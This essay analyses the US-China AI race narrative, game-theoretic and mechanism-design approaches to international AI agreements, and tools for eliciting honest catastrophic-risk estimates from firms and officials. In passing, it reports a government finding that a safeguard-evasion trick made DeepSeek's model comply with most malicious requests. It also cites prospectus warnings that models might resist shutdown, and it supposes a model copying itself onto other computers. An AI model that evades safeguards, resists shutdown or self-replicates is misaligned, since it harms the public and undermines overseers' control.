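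The comparison with China also fit this order poorly, because the order was partly meant to protect American banks, hospitals and government systems from cyberattacks. If a review shortens the US lead by 0.2 units but prevents attacks as harmful as losing 0.3 units, the United States benefits from the review regardless of what China does.

### The same suspicion in Beijing

China's Global AI Governance Initiative, launched in October 2023, called for AI to remain under human control. It also opposed technological monopolies that disrupt supply chains and "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI. It named no country, but the United States had imposed broad controls on chip exports to China a year earlier. A Chinese official who believed this complaint about American motives would expect the United States to use safety as an excuse for holding China back.

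A Chinese adviser who wanted to tell his leaders that Americans ignore AI risk would also have plenty to cite, including Trump's "hoax" remarks. In the summer of 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which begins by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that at a meeting in Shanghai at the time, a Chinese participant said the plan made it very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for guardrails. This is one person's account, but it fits the mechanism that Kydd's theory predicts.

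### Is China racing?

China's published plans show little sign of a race to AGI. Its main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. According to Transformer, the government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state-led AGI project would need. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

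However, a government can stay out of a race because it is worried or because it doesn't think there is anything to win. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that most of China's influential policy advisers are unconvinced that AGI is imminent. The advisers' doubt is a reason to expect Chinese restraint for now, but it is little evidence of whether China is worried about the risks, and the restraint might not last if those advisers changed their minds. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have already said they want to build AGI.

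Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China is not obviously behaving as if it were racing, "at any rate in public". The public evidence is limited because a secret programme would leave few traces in published plans, although its data centres would be harder to hide.

### Does China take the danger seriously?

The evidence is mixed, and much of it concerns risks that are not catastrophic.

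| Evidence | For concern about catastrophic risk | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | Since August 2023, many public chatbots have needed a security assessment | The rules deal heavily with political content and exempt models not offered to the public |
| National frameworks | A 2024 safety framework lists loss of human control as a future risk | It is voluntary; China still had no general AI law in 2025 |
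| Experts | Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, helps to lead international dialogues on extreme risks | Advisers may not have much influence on firms or the security services |
| Developers | Zhipu joined the safety commitments that AI firms made in Seoul in 2024 | Chinese firms publish less about safety than the leading American firms |

In January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that a driver can't confidently press the accelerator without being sure of the brakes. The following month, Chinese AI policy experts and scientists launched, with government support, a counterpart to the AI safety institutes abroad. Ding's comparison committed the government to nothing, and a new institute costs a large state very little, so a government that was only mildly concerned could have done both.

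Enforcement is hard to judge from outside. The authorities have long experience making companies censor political topics, so they can control AI developers when they want to. It's unclear whether they would delay a profitable model because it might help someone make a biological weapon.

Safety reporting is the best evidence for the American sceptics. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, graded seven developers. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, while Zhipu and DeepSeek got an F. The grades depended partly on what each firm had published, so they may have understated what the Chinese firms did in private.

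In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. The centre is part of a government that competes with China, but others can check the result because DeepSeek's model is free to download. Weak safeguards could come from indifference to risk, or from a smaller budget and a belief that the model isn't capable enough to do great harm.

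Official talks have produced some results. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes a meeting on AI between the US and Chinese governments in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the Trump administration announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the Chinese side called simply an AI dialogue.

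The Common Dreams opinion article *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* criticizes the September summit for producing little of substance. It suggests that leaders who really believed in an existential contest would have discussed AI more seriously, and calls the China threat "a performative manipulation". But governments that distrust each other also struggle to agree on anything substantial, so we would expect a thin agreement if both sides meant what they said. We would learn more if either government used the new channel to report an incident that embarrassed one of its own companies.

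Some people in power in China do discuss and regulate AI risk. But neither China's leaders nor America's have shown that they are worried enough about it to accept a heavy burden.

### Critics of the race narrative

Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the best-known criticism in his chapter *The most dangerous fiction*, where he writes that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote the chapter, think that some of these actors probably believe the story and that others may be exaggerating on purpose. They compare the technology industry with earlier lobbies that had privileged information and an interest in rivalry, and exaggerated foreign threats.

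Many of the critics rely on the same research. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the article in The Wire China and the paper that Transformer's account draws on, and both Rendall and colleagues and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite him for their view of China. He may still be right, but the critics' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently.

Others reach similar conclusions for different reasons. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that since the mid-2010s, people with industry motives have mainly used the idea of an arms race to resist regulation. According to an article in Lawfare, AI competition has no finish line and knowledge leaks, so a leader who races ahead often speeds up its competitors. In the assurance game, this would lower the payoff from racing alone and reduce the trust that restraint requires. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse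 race*, doubts that even a selfish country benefits from going fast. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition and the risks are real but thinks Washington is basing its strategy on an incomplete picture.

Washington's conduct also fits poorly with the claim that it is racing China. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 to China under certain conditions. A government that feared a Chinese victory above all else would probably not do this. But Sacks argues that it is better for Chinese AI to depend on American chips than for China to learn to make its own.

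### Racing against a worried rival

The best reply to the critics is that China may be worried and still race if it doesn't trust the other side. Suppose there is a 90% chance that China's leaders are seriously concerned, that concerned leaders would hold back 70% of the time, and that unconcerned leaders never would. The chance that China holds back is then 63%. With the original payoffs, the United States can expect 2.52 from restraint and 2.63 from racing, so racing is slightly better even though China is very probably worried. *China won't win the AI race*, a post on LessWrong, sketches a similar argument that racing is justified if the two sides can't coordinate, but calls it "sloppy" and adds that anyone who accepts it should deeply regret the race and look for a way out.

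The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made a more ambitious case in June 2024. He argued that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment to make its systems safe, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might start a war before the United States had won, or refuse the terms offered afterwards. They also doubt that Washington would spend its lead on safety, since the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. Aschenbrenner later started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres. This gives him a financial interest in the race, but it also suggests that he believes his own forecasts.

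Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They reply that no rival is certain to race, and that a country can change how likely its rival is to do so. In the example, the United States would do better to hold back if it could raise, from 70% to 75%, the chance that a worried China would also hold back, because p would then be 67.5%.

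Some safety measures don't require rivals to trust each other. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries gained from avoiding an accident, and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets. If the Soviets had been careless about accidents, that would have been a reason to share the designs sooner.

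## Can an agreement make honest reports of concern worthwhile?

In the joint programme that costs 12, concerned states understate their concern because the cost-sharing rule rewards them for it. Mechanism designers look for rules that would not reward understatement.

A rule is incentive-compatible if telling the truth is each party's best choice. The revelation principle states that any outcome that strategic parties reach under some rule can also be reached under an incentive-compatible one. In the original example, a concerned state reported its true value of 10 about 71% of the time and otherwise reported 4. A mediator could instead ask each state for its true value in confidence. If a state said 10, the mediator would report 10 on its behalf with 71% probability and 4 otherwise. The state would have no reason to lie to the mediator, because the mediator would already misreport the value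 as often as the state would have chosen to.

The programme would still fail as often as before, so the principle does not remove the drawbacks of getting honest reports. It is useful because it lets theorists study only the rules under which participants report honestly. If none of those rules can achieve a goal, no other rule can either.

### Paying for changing the outcome

After Samuelson, many economists doubted that any rule could get people to report honestly how much they value a public good. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found such rules in the early 1970s. *Letter Concerning Originality in Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) quotes the Nobel prize committee as writing that this "came as a surprise". Clarke and Groves's result assumes that the amount people would pay for the good doesn't depend on how rich they are.

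Clarke's version, the pivot rule, would work like this in the joint programme:

1. Each state reports its value. If the reports add up to at least 12, the programme goes ahead and each state pays 6.
2. If one state's report changed the outcome, that state also pays a charge equal to what the change cost the other.

| True values | Outcome | Charge | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | Goes ahead | None | 4 and 4 |
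| 10 and 4 | Goes ahead | 2, paid by the state with a value of 10 | 2 and −2 |
| 4 and 4 | Does not go ahead | None | 0 and 0 |

In the middle row, the less concerned state would prefer no programme, since it pays 6 for something worth 4 to it. The programme goes ahead because of the concerned state's report, which leaves the less concerned state 2 worse off, so the concerned state pays a charge of 2.

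Neither state can gain by lying, whatever the other reports. If the concerned state reported 4, it would lose the programme and its gain of 2. If the less concerned state reported 0 to stop the programme, it would deprive its partner of a gain of 4 and pay a charge of 4, which is worse than losing 2.

But the less concerned state loses 2 if its partner is concerned, and 1 on average, so it would not join. The rule violates the participation constraint, the requirement that each party do at least as well inside an agreement as outside it. Mehra, Mukherjee and Dutta (2012), in *Toward a Framework for Implementation of Climate Change Treaty through Self-enforcing Mechanisms*, propose adapting a rule of this family to climate treaties and acknowledge that no authority above states could enforce one.

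Giving the charge of 2 to the less concerned state would let that state break even, but it would also give a concerned state a reason to lie when its partner is also concerned. By reporting 4, the concerned state would collect the 2 and gain 6 instead of 4.

Honesty can still be worthwhile on average. If each state is concerned half the time, and its partner is honest, a concerned state can expect

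honesty: ½ × 4 + ½ × 2 = 3

reporting 4: ½ × 6 + ½ × 0 = 3

so it has no reason to lie, though not much reason to be honest either. When only one state was concerned, the original rule charged it 8.57 and its partner 3.43. This rule charges them 8 and 4, and that small change would be enough to get every worthwhile programme built.

The agreement stops making honesty worthwhile if states are concerned more than half the time. At 60%, a concerned state expects 3.2 from honesty and 3.6 from understating, because its partner is more likely to pay. No other way of dividing the cost would help. A less concerned state must at least break even, and a concerned state must expect at least the 3.6 it could get by imitating a less concerned one. Together, the two states would need 4.32 on average, but the programme creates only 3.84, so someone else would have to contribute the missing 0.48.

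### Why the four aims conflict

An ideal rule would get every worthwhile programme built, make honesty each party's best choice, need no outside subsidy and leave nobody worse off for joining. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that generally no rule can do all four when a buyer and a seller each know only their own value for a good. Slechten explains that this applies when their ranges of possible values overlap. A government that offered to pay a rival to limit the rival's AI training would be in this position if neither knew whether the payer valued the limit more than the rival would lose by accepting it.

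The result has exceptions. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) drop the assumption that wealth doesn't affect what people will pay, and find that efficient trade is sometimes possible. The joint programme also avoids the conflict when the odds are even, partly because each state has only two possible values, so there are few lies to prevent.

The problem gets worse with more participants. Suppose that 100 states could build a programme that costs 600, and that each values it at 10 or 4 with equal probability. Their combined value would exceed the cost more than 99.9% of the time, so one state's report would hardly ever affect whether the programme went ahead. A concerned state could report 4 and still get the programme. A rule that kept reports honest could therefore charge it hardly more than a less concerned state, which would pay at most 4, and would raise little more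 than 400 of the 600 needed. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (1990) that, in cases like this, the chance of getting the public good falls towards zero as the number of participants grows. An AI agreement among the few countries with frontier developers would suffer less from this problem than one that needed payments from a hundred.

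### A quota that ignores reports

One response is to make an agreement that doesn't depend on countries' reports. *Dynamic Mechanism Design for a Global Commons* (Harrison and Lagunoff, 2013) models countries that draw on a shared resource, such as the carbon stored in forests and fossil fuels. Only the country itself knows how much it values using the resource compared with conserving it. An international agency can recommend quotas but can't enforce them. If countries are patient enough and do not pay one another, the best quota is the same whatever they report.

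In a one-period example, ten countries share a stock of 1,000 units. On average, half of them give their own use a weight of 60% and conservation 40%, while the rest give their own use only 20%. If the agency knew each country's weight, it would allow the first group 60 units each and the second 20. But conservation benefits everyone, so each country would rather leave it to the others. Even a country with a weight of 20% would like to use 128 units if the others used 40 each, so it would claim a weight of 60% if higher reports earned higher quotas. Quotas of 30 and 50 would fail for the same reason. The agency's best choice is 40 for everyone, which conserves as much on average as the ideal quotas would, but gives the first group too little and the second too much.

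Harrison and Lagunoff calculate that payments between countries could restore the ideal quotas. They doubt that this is politically feasible, because countries with high needs would have to pay those with low needs, and they expect the countries with high needs to increasingly be the poorer ones.

The model's method of enforcement would be hard to copy for AI. Countries in the model punish cheating by using up more of the resource, and they back each threat with a worse one. This works because the harm from depletion has no upper limit. The equivalent for AI would be a threat to develop it more recklessly, and the governments that most feared a catastrophe would be the least likely to carry out that threat.

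### A choice between effort and payment

*A Mechanism Design Approach to Climate Agreements* (Martimort and Sand-Zantman, 2013) allows payments and lets countries reveal their costs by choosing from a menu. The paper distinguishes two kinds of free-riding. A country can join but claim that its costs are too high for it to do much, or it can stay out. Paying efficient countries more discourages the first kind, but inefficient countries have to provide the money, which gives them more reason to stay out.

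In one example, a country keeps 65% of the benefit of its own effort and the rest goes to the whole world. Countries' efficiency, θ, is spread evenly from 1 to 2. Without an agreement, each country would make an effort of 0.65θ, but an effort of θ would be best for the world. The agreement offers two options.

| | Effort | Payment into a common fund | Subsidy from the fund | Countries that choose it |
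|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay only | 0.65θ | 0.14 | None | The 30% with θ below 1.3 |
| Pay and do more | θ | 0.52 | 0.35 per unit of effort | The 70% with θ above 1.3 |

The most efficient country receives 0.70 in subsidies and has a net gain of 0.18 on the payments. The least efficient countries make no extra effort and pay 0.14, because the others' extra effort is worth exactly that much to them.

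The payments in the table follow from Martimort and Sand-Zantman's formulas. Their 2013 version gives 0.19 and 0.565 instead, which would collect more than the fund pays out. It also reports that the menu loses only 10.7% of the welfare that the best possible rule would achieve. That can't be right either, because it puts welfare under that rule at 0.37, while the formulas give 0.66 even with no agreement. The formulas give 0.73 with the menu and 0.75 if every country makes its best effort, so the menu achieves about 77% of the possible gain. This supports their conclusion that a simple menu can do well.

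They also find that honesty is easier to achieve when more of the benefit goes abroad. In this example, an agreement could get the best effort from every country if at least half of the benefit went abroad. This is encouraging for AI, since most of the benefit of preventing a global catastrophe goes to people in other countries.

All of this assumes that everyone can observe effort, and that if one country refuses to sign, all the others abandon the agreement. If the others carried on without that country, no agreement that kept countries honest could be better than having no agreement. If they could commit to the harshest possible punishment for refusing, they could achieve the best outcome, but Martimort and Sand-Zantman call this second case unrealistic.

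### Checking what countries report

An agreement could also reduce private information directly. Slechten models two countries that can have an international agency certify their costs of cutting pollution before they negotiate. They decide whether to do so before they know those costs. Certification makes an efficient agreement possible, but a country that can cut pollution efficiently gives up the extra payment it could otherwise demand for reporting its costs honestly.

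If average efficiency is 100, and every value in the range is equally likely, the results are as follows.

| Range of possible efficiency | What happens |
|---|---|
| 67 to 133, or narrower | An efficient agreement is possible without certification |
| Wider, up to about 9 to 191 | Neither country certifies |
| From there to about 7 to 193 | One country certifies, or each does so with some probability |
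| Wider still | Both countries certify |

Over most of the range where certification would help, neither country volunteers to certify. Each would like to keep its own costs secret while the other certifies.

The prospects are better in a simplified version where countries already know their own costs. Refusing certification then suggests that a country is hiding low costs, and both countries accept it if the range of possible efficiency is wider than 60 to 140. This version is probably closer to the situation with AI, because governments and firms would know something about their costs before talks began.

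Certification has a precedent in the agreements on acid rain. The 1979 convention on air pollution set up a structure for gathering national data but set no targets. A 1994 protocol on sulphur based its national targets on models that scientists from many countries had built together. Slechten argues that this made the results harder to dispute.

McAllister and Schnakenberg (2021), in *Designing the Optimal International Climate Agreement with Variability in Commitments*, consider checking countries' reports after they are made. Without investigations, the best agreement that includes everyone gives every country the same quota, as in Harrison and Lagunoff's model. If an international organisation can investigate reports and penalise false ones, it can set quotas that fit each country's needs.

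The organisation doesn't have to investigate everyone. If a country gains g from a successful lie and loses L when caught, both compared with honesty, it will tell the truth as long as

chance of investigation ≥ g ÷ (g + L).

If g is 3 and L is 27, a 10% chance of investigation is enough. If L is only 3, the organisation has to investigate half the time. It can therefore manage with fewer inspectors if the penalties are more severe.

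International organisations rarely have the power to punish states, so McAllister and Schnakenberg suggest that members could withdraw trade cooperation from a country that lies about its concern. Suppose each of ten countries gains 1 a year from trade cooperation with each partner, and values each year's gains at 90% of the previous year's. A country that lost all nine partners from next year on would lose gains worth 81 to it today. But each partner would also lose its gains from trade with that country, so the partners might prefer to forgive the lie.

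If penalties are weak, it may be better to let some countries stay out of the agreement. A quota that every country will sign has to be loose enough for the least willing one. McAllister and Schnakenberg give an example where a stricter quota for fewer countries produces higher total welfare. An AI agreement might likewise achieve more with strict limits on a few leading states than with weak limits on all, unless the states outside it could catch up quickly.

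### What inspectors could check for AI

Some of the information in an AI negotiation could be checked, like a country's pollution costs. Inspectors could count chips, examine records of training runs and repeat safety tests. An auditor could use contracts to estimate what a delay would cost a developer. A state that exaggerated these costs to get an exemption would risk being caught.

A penalty can deter a government from lying about its beliefs only if there is some chance of detecting the lie. Lies about catastrophic risk are hard to detect because two governments could see the same test results and honestly put the risk at 1% and 10%. Private papers might expose a lie, but officials who expected inspections would be careful what they wrote.

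Under Martimort and Sand-Zantman's menu, countries don't have to report their beliefs, but their willingness to pay still depends on them. In the example, countries pay 0.14 because the others' extra effort is worth that much to them. A government that thought the danger half as great would value the effort at 0.07 and refuse to pay. Slechten points out that a fixed payment therefore doesn't suit cases where the private information is about benefits. Such a payment could work for AI if governments broadly agreed about the danger and differed mainly in what safety would cost them, which isn't the case now.

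The pivot rule can also fail when one state has evidence that would change another's estimate of the danger. Suppose state A has secret test results showing that the joint programme is worth 7 to each state, while state B, which hasn't seen them, values it at 4. Both report honestly, but their reports add up to only 11, so the programme doesn't go ahead even though it is really worth 14. If A shared its results and B believed them, each would report 7 and gain 1. Nobody can certify a belief, but certified test results could therefore help by giving both states better grounds for their estimates.

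A limit that ignores reports, such as the same cap on training runs for every developer, is the easiest of these solutions to apply to AI. But governments would still have to agree on the level of the cap, and could misrepresent their concern in those talks. Harrison and Lagunoff avoid this problem by assuming that everyone already knows how likely each level of need is. For AI, governments disagree about those probabilities.

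Any such agreement also has to keep its members. Slechten requires that each country expect to gain when it signs, but notes that in practice countries can withdraw without penalty once they see the outcome of the negotiations. A country that had agreed to pay for a programme might leave when it learned that its share was high. With AI, it might also leave later, for instance if a breakthrough made racing look more profitable.

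The threat to abandon an agreement if one member leaves is more believable between AI rivals than between countries cutting emissions. In Martimort and Sand-Zantman's model, a country still benefits from cutting its own emissions after another withdraws, so it would hurt itself by dropping all its efforts. In the assurance game between the United States and China, each prefers to race if the other does. Each could therefore expect the other to resume racing if it left, which gives both a reason to stay. A small country with no frontier developer could leave without provoking that response and would still enjoy most of the safety the others provide.

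## Can firms and officials be made to state their risk estimates truthfully?

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way of grading weather forecasters that gives them a reason to report what they believe. His quadratic score is the square of the difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who must pay in proportion to this score can expect to pay least by reporting their true belief. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

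Suppose a firm privately puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years at 10%, and must pay its score multiplied by a stake, S. It can expect to pay

reporting 10%: 0.1 × (1 − 0.10)² + 0.9 × 0.10² = 0.0900 of the stake

reporting 2%: 0.1 × (1 − 0.02)² + 0.9 × 0.02² = 0.0964 of the stake

The lie costs the firm (0.10 − 0.02)², or 0.0064, of its stake. If the lie also saves the firm a safety burden worth K, honesty pays only if the stake exceeds K/0.0064, or about 156K. To stop a firm from lying to avoid a $50 million burden, a regulator would need a stake of about $7.8 billion. An official whose career would gain $20,000 from a low risk estimate would have to stake over $3 million.

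Other proper rules need smaller stakes. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster pays the stake multiplied by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The same lie then costs 0.084 of the stake, so a stake of about 12K is enough. But the firm that reported 2% would owe 3.9 times its stake, or about 46K, after a catastrophe.

Both rules depend on collecting money after a catastrophe, when the firm may be bankrupt or nobody may be left to collect. If the firm expects to pay nothing in that case, it cares only about what it will owe if there is no catastrophe. Under the quadratic rule, it would then owe 0.01 of the stake for an honest report of 10% and 0.0004 for a report of 2%, so its best report is zero. If the regulator could collect half of what the firm owed after a catastrophe, the firm's best report would be 5.3%. Taking a deposit in advance doesn't solve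 the problem, because the firm's owners can't use a refund if the catastrophe kills them.

If the decade passes without a catastrophe, the liar will also look like the better forecaster. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* uses a thought experiment to show that a track record reveals little about how well someone estimates small probabilities. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and the other gives the same probabilities but never goes below 1%. Under the Brier score, each would have to make about a trillion forecasts for us to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better score. The number is so large partly because the two forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, tens of thousands of forecasts would be enough, but an event that can happen only once doesn't allow even that many.

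### Rewards that need no outcome

Some methods pay people by comparing their answers with other people's, so nobody has to wait for a catastrophe. Drazen Prelec published the best known, the Bayesian truth serum, in Science in 2004. Each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer. An answer earns

ln(share of people who gave it ÷ average predicted share)

where the average is geometric, and a second score rewards accurate predictions. People thus do well by giving answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Someone who is worried about AI takes his own worry as a sign that others are worried too, so he expects the group to underestimate how common it is.

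Suppose a regulator asks a large group of AI researchers whether they are worried. Before consulting their own opinions, all of them think it equally likely that 60% or 20% of the group is worried. A worried researcher then puts the chance of the higher share at 75%, and an unworried one puts it at 33%. If everyone is honest, the answers earn these scores:

| Share who are worried | "Worried" earns | "Not worried" earns |
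|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| 20% | −0.59 | 0.24 |

A worried researcher can expect to gain 0.11 by telling the truth and lose 0.19 by lying. The difference is 0.30, so a stake of about 3.3K would keep him honest. The regulator could pay him the same day.

In peer prediction, proposed by Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser in 2005, respondents give only their own answers. The organiser converts each answer into a forecast of what another respondent will say, using odds the organiser must already know, and scores that forecast. In the example, "worried" becomes a forecast of a 50% chance that the other person is worried, and "not worried" a forecast of 33%. Under the quadratic rule, lying costs a worried researcher an expected (0.50 − 0.33)², or 0.028, of the stake, so the stake must be about 36K to offset a gain of K from lying.

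Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. According to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, it did as well as conventional scoring in settings such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies. The Forecasting Research Institute used it in a 2022 tournament, where the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among expert forecasters. Those medians are now public, so future participants could copy them. A forecaster who privately believed the chance was 10% but expected the others to write 3% would score best by writing 3% too.

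The truth serum has had one encouraging test. In a study published in 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec asked over 2,000 psychologists about their own questionable research practices. They told some of the psychologists that Prelec's scores would determine a donation to charity, and that honest answers would increase it. In that group 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. The relative difference was much smaller for milder practices. For example, 66.5% admitted to leaving some of a study's measures out of a paper, compared with 63.4% of the others. Nobody knows the true rates, and the psychologists answered anonymously and had no burden to avoid by lying.

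In a 2014 online experiment by Xi Alice Gao and colleagues, participants played a repeated game and learned to coordinate on uninformative answers when they were paid through peer prediction. Most players were truthful when they received a flat payment instead.

Collusion would be easier still among a few AI firms that all wanted a low figure. If two worried chief executives agree to say they are not worried, each pays 0.11 of the stake under the peer prediction rule above. Each could expect to pay 0.25 if both were honest, so the rule would reward them for lying. The truth serum is a little more robust. In the version where everyone's scores add up to zero, five executives who all say "not worried" and predict that everyone will say so will each score zero. An honest group would also average zero, so lying doesn't change the group's average, but the executives still escape the burden.

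A regulator could make collusion harder by mixing the executives with several hundred independent researchers. But the serum assumes that people start from the same information and differ only in their own opinions, and executives have seen models and test results that outsiders have not.

### Forecasting test results and incidents

Firms could instead forecast near-term events, such as whether testers will get round a new model's safeguards within a week, or how many serious incidents the firm will have this year. Suppose a firm forecasts 20 such events a year, believes each has a 30% chance, but reports 10%. It loses 0.04 of the stake on each event, or 0.8 in total, so a stake of only 1.25K per event would deter the lie.

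These forecasts would show whether a firm understood its own models, but not whether it was honest about the chance of a catastrophe. A good record may not even show that the firm's honest estimate of that chance is reliable. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the example of a forecaster who predicts elections very well and then announces that aliens will land within a year.

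Regulators would learn more by asking how much each near-term event would change the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose an executive puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2%, the chance that a model will learn to copy itself onto other computers at 25%, and the chance of a catastrophe if that happens at 10%. The last two figures imply a risk of at least 2.5%, so he can't consistently believe all three. A careful liar would avoid the contradiction by lowering the 10% to 5%. But if such a model then appeared, he would have to raise his estimate of the risk to 5% or explain why not.

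Firms also influence the outcomes they would be forecasting. A developer that had predicted few incidents would have a reason not to report any that occurred, and one that chose its own tests could pick easy ones. Someone other than the developer would have to run the tests and count the incidents.

### Laws against false statements

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has banned developers of frontier models from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage that risk. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, shows that the ban applies beyond official filings, so it could cover an interview or an essay. The act also bars large developers (those with over $500 million in annual revenue) from misleading people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

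The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A sincere executive could therefore still break the law by making a false claim without a reasonable basis. In principle, the ban covers wishful thinking as well as lies, but a court would find it hard to call an estimate of 2% unreasonable when experts disagree so widely.

The act covers only what developers say about their own models. It probably wouldn't apply to an executive who called fears about AI in general overblown, or to investors, campaigners or government officials. It also sets a low threshold for catastrophic risk, which includes an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

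The penalties are small. Only the state's attorney general can sue, only large developers can be fined, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. If a firm thinks it has a 10% chance of being caught, the expected fine for one false statement is at most $100,000. At those odds, the fine would have to be at least $500 million to deter a lie worth $50 million.

New York's RAISE Act has the same ban and the same exception. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The amending bill on the New York State Senate's website sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and rules out private lawsuits under the act. Before it was amended, the act would have allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, according to Mondaq. The final ban covers more statements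 than an earlier version, which the National Law Review describes as covering only knowing falsehoods and omissions in documents that the act required.

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that federal law also impose civil penalties for false statements and require risk reports at least every six months (The Decoder). A company planning to lie about risk would be unlikely to ask for this unless it expected fines as low as California's.

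An early dispute over SB 53 suggests that violations may be hard to prove, because firms write their own safety promises and can word them ambiguously. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026).

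### What companies tell investors

Securities law can impose much larger losses. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in November. If it had understated a risk, and the share price fell 5% below what buyers had paid when the truth came out, those buyers could claim about $4 billion.

Anthropic's prospectus, however, shows how little such disclosure reveals about probabilities. Its risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The company warned that models might "resist shutdown" (CBS News) and that AI systems could take harmful actions "at scale without human intervention" (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). It makes judgement calls about which models are safe enough to release, and doesn't guarantee that it will get them right (NDTV Profit,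 *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). Someone could have written all of this whether they thought the chance of disaster was one in a thousand or one in three.

Investors usually sue over risks that a company left out or played down, so its lawyers have good reason to list every risk. The threat of lawsuits discourages understatement but does little to prevent exaggeration. The prospectus is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's managers are frightened, though it would make it harder for them to tell investors later that they had seen no danger.

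Opinions can count as misleading too. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held in the Omnicare case that a sincere opinion in a share offering is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But investors can sue if the speaker did not believe the opinion, or if it was misleading because the speaker left out facts about its basis. They could therefore sue a chief executive who told them the risk was 2% if an internal message showed that he thought it was 10%.

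Compliance records may provide evidence that a company's public statements are misleading. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes a lawsuit against General Motors and its driverless car company, Cruise. In October 2023 a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. The company publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, but it had to tell regulators what really happened. In March 2025 a court let key claims go ahead, partly because the regulatory record contradicted the company's public account.

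Connecticut has gone further towards recording private beliefs. Pao and colleagues explain that its new law requires large frontier developers to send their directors a quarterly summary of anonymised internal reports about catastrophic risk. If a company gave investors a more reassuring account and its shares fell after an AI disaster, the investors could use those summaries to argue that it knew the risk was greater than it said. This threat has the same weakness as a scoring rule, because it works only if the company and the courts survive the disaster, so it should work better for smaller incidents.

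Outsiders can also compare drafts of a prospectus, because US rules require companies to make their confidential drafts public before they start marketing the shares. Anthropic submitted its prospectus confidentially on 1 June (Anthropic (2026)) and published it in October. If a later draft described the same danger more mildly, investigators could ask who had changed it and why, though the reason might be new safeguards or a lawyer's caution.

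### Employees and embedded evaluators

Employees are best placed to notice when a firm's public and private estimates differ. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. It also protects these employees when they report that the developer has broken the act, for example by making a false public statement about risk. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

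But SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. A sales manager who heard the chief executive contradict his speeches would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also doesn't protect disclosures to the press, so it wouldn't cover an employee who published an essay like Jacob Coxon's while still at the company. New York's final act has no whistleblower section, although an earlier version protected employees, according to the National Law Review.

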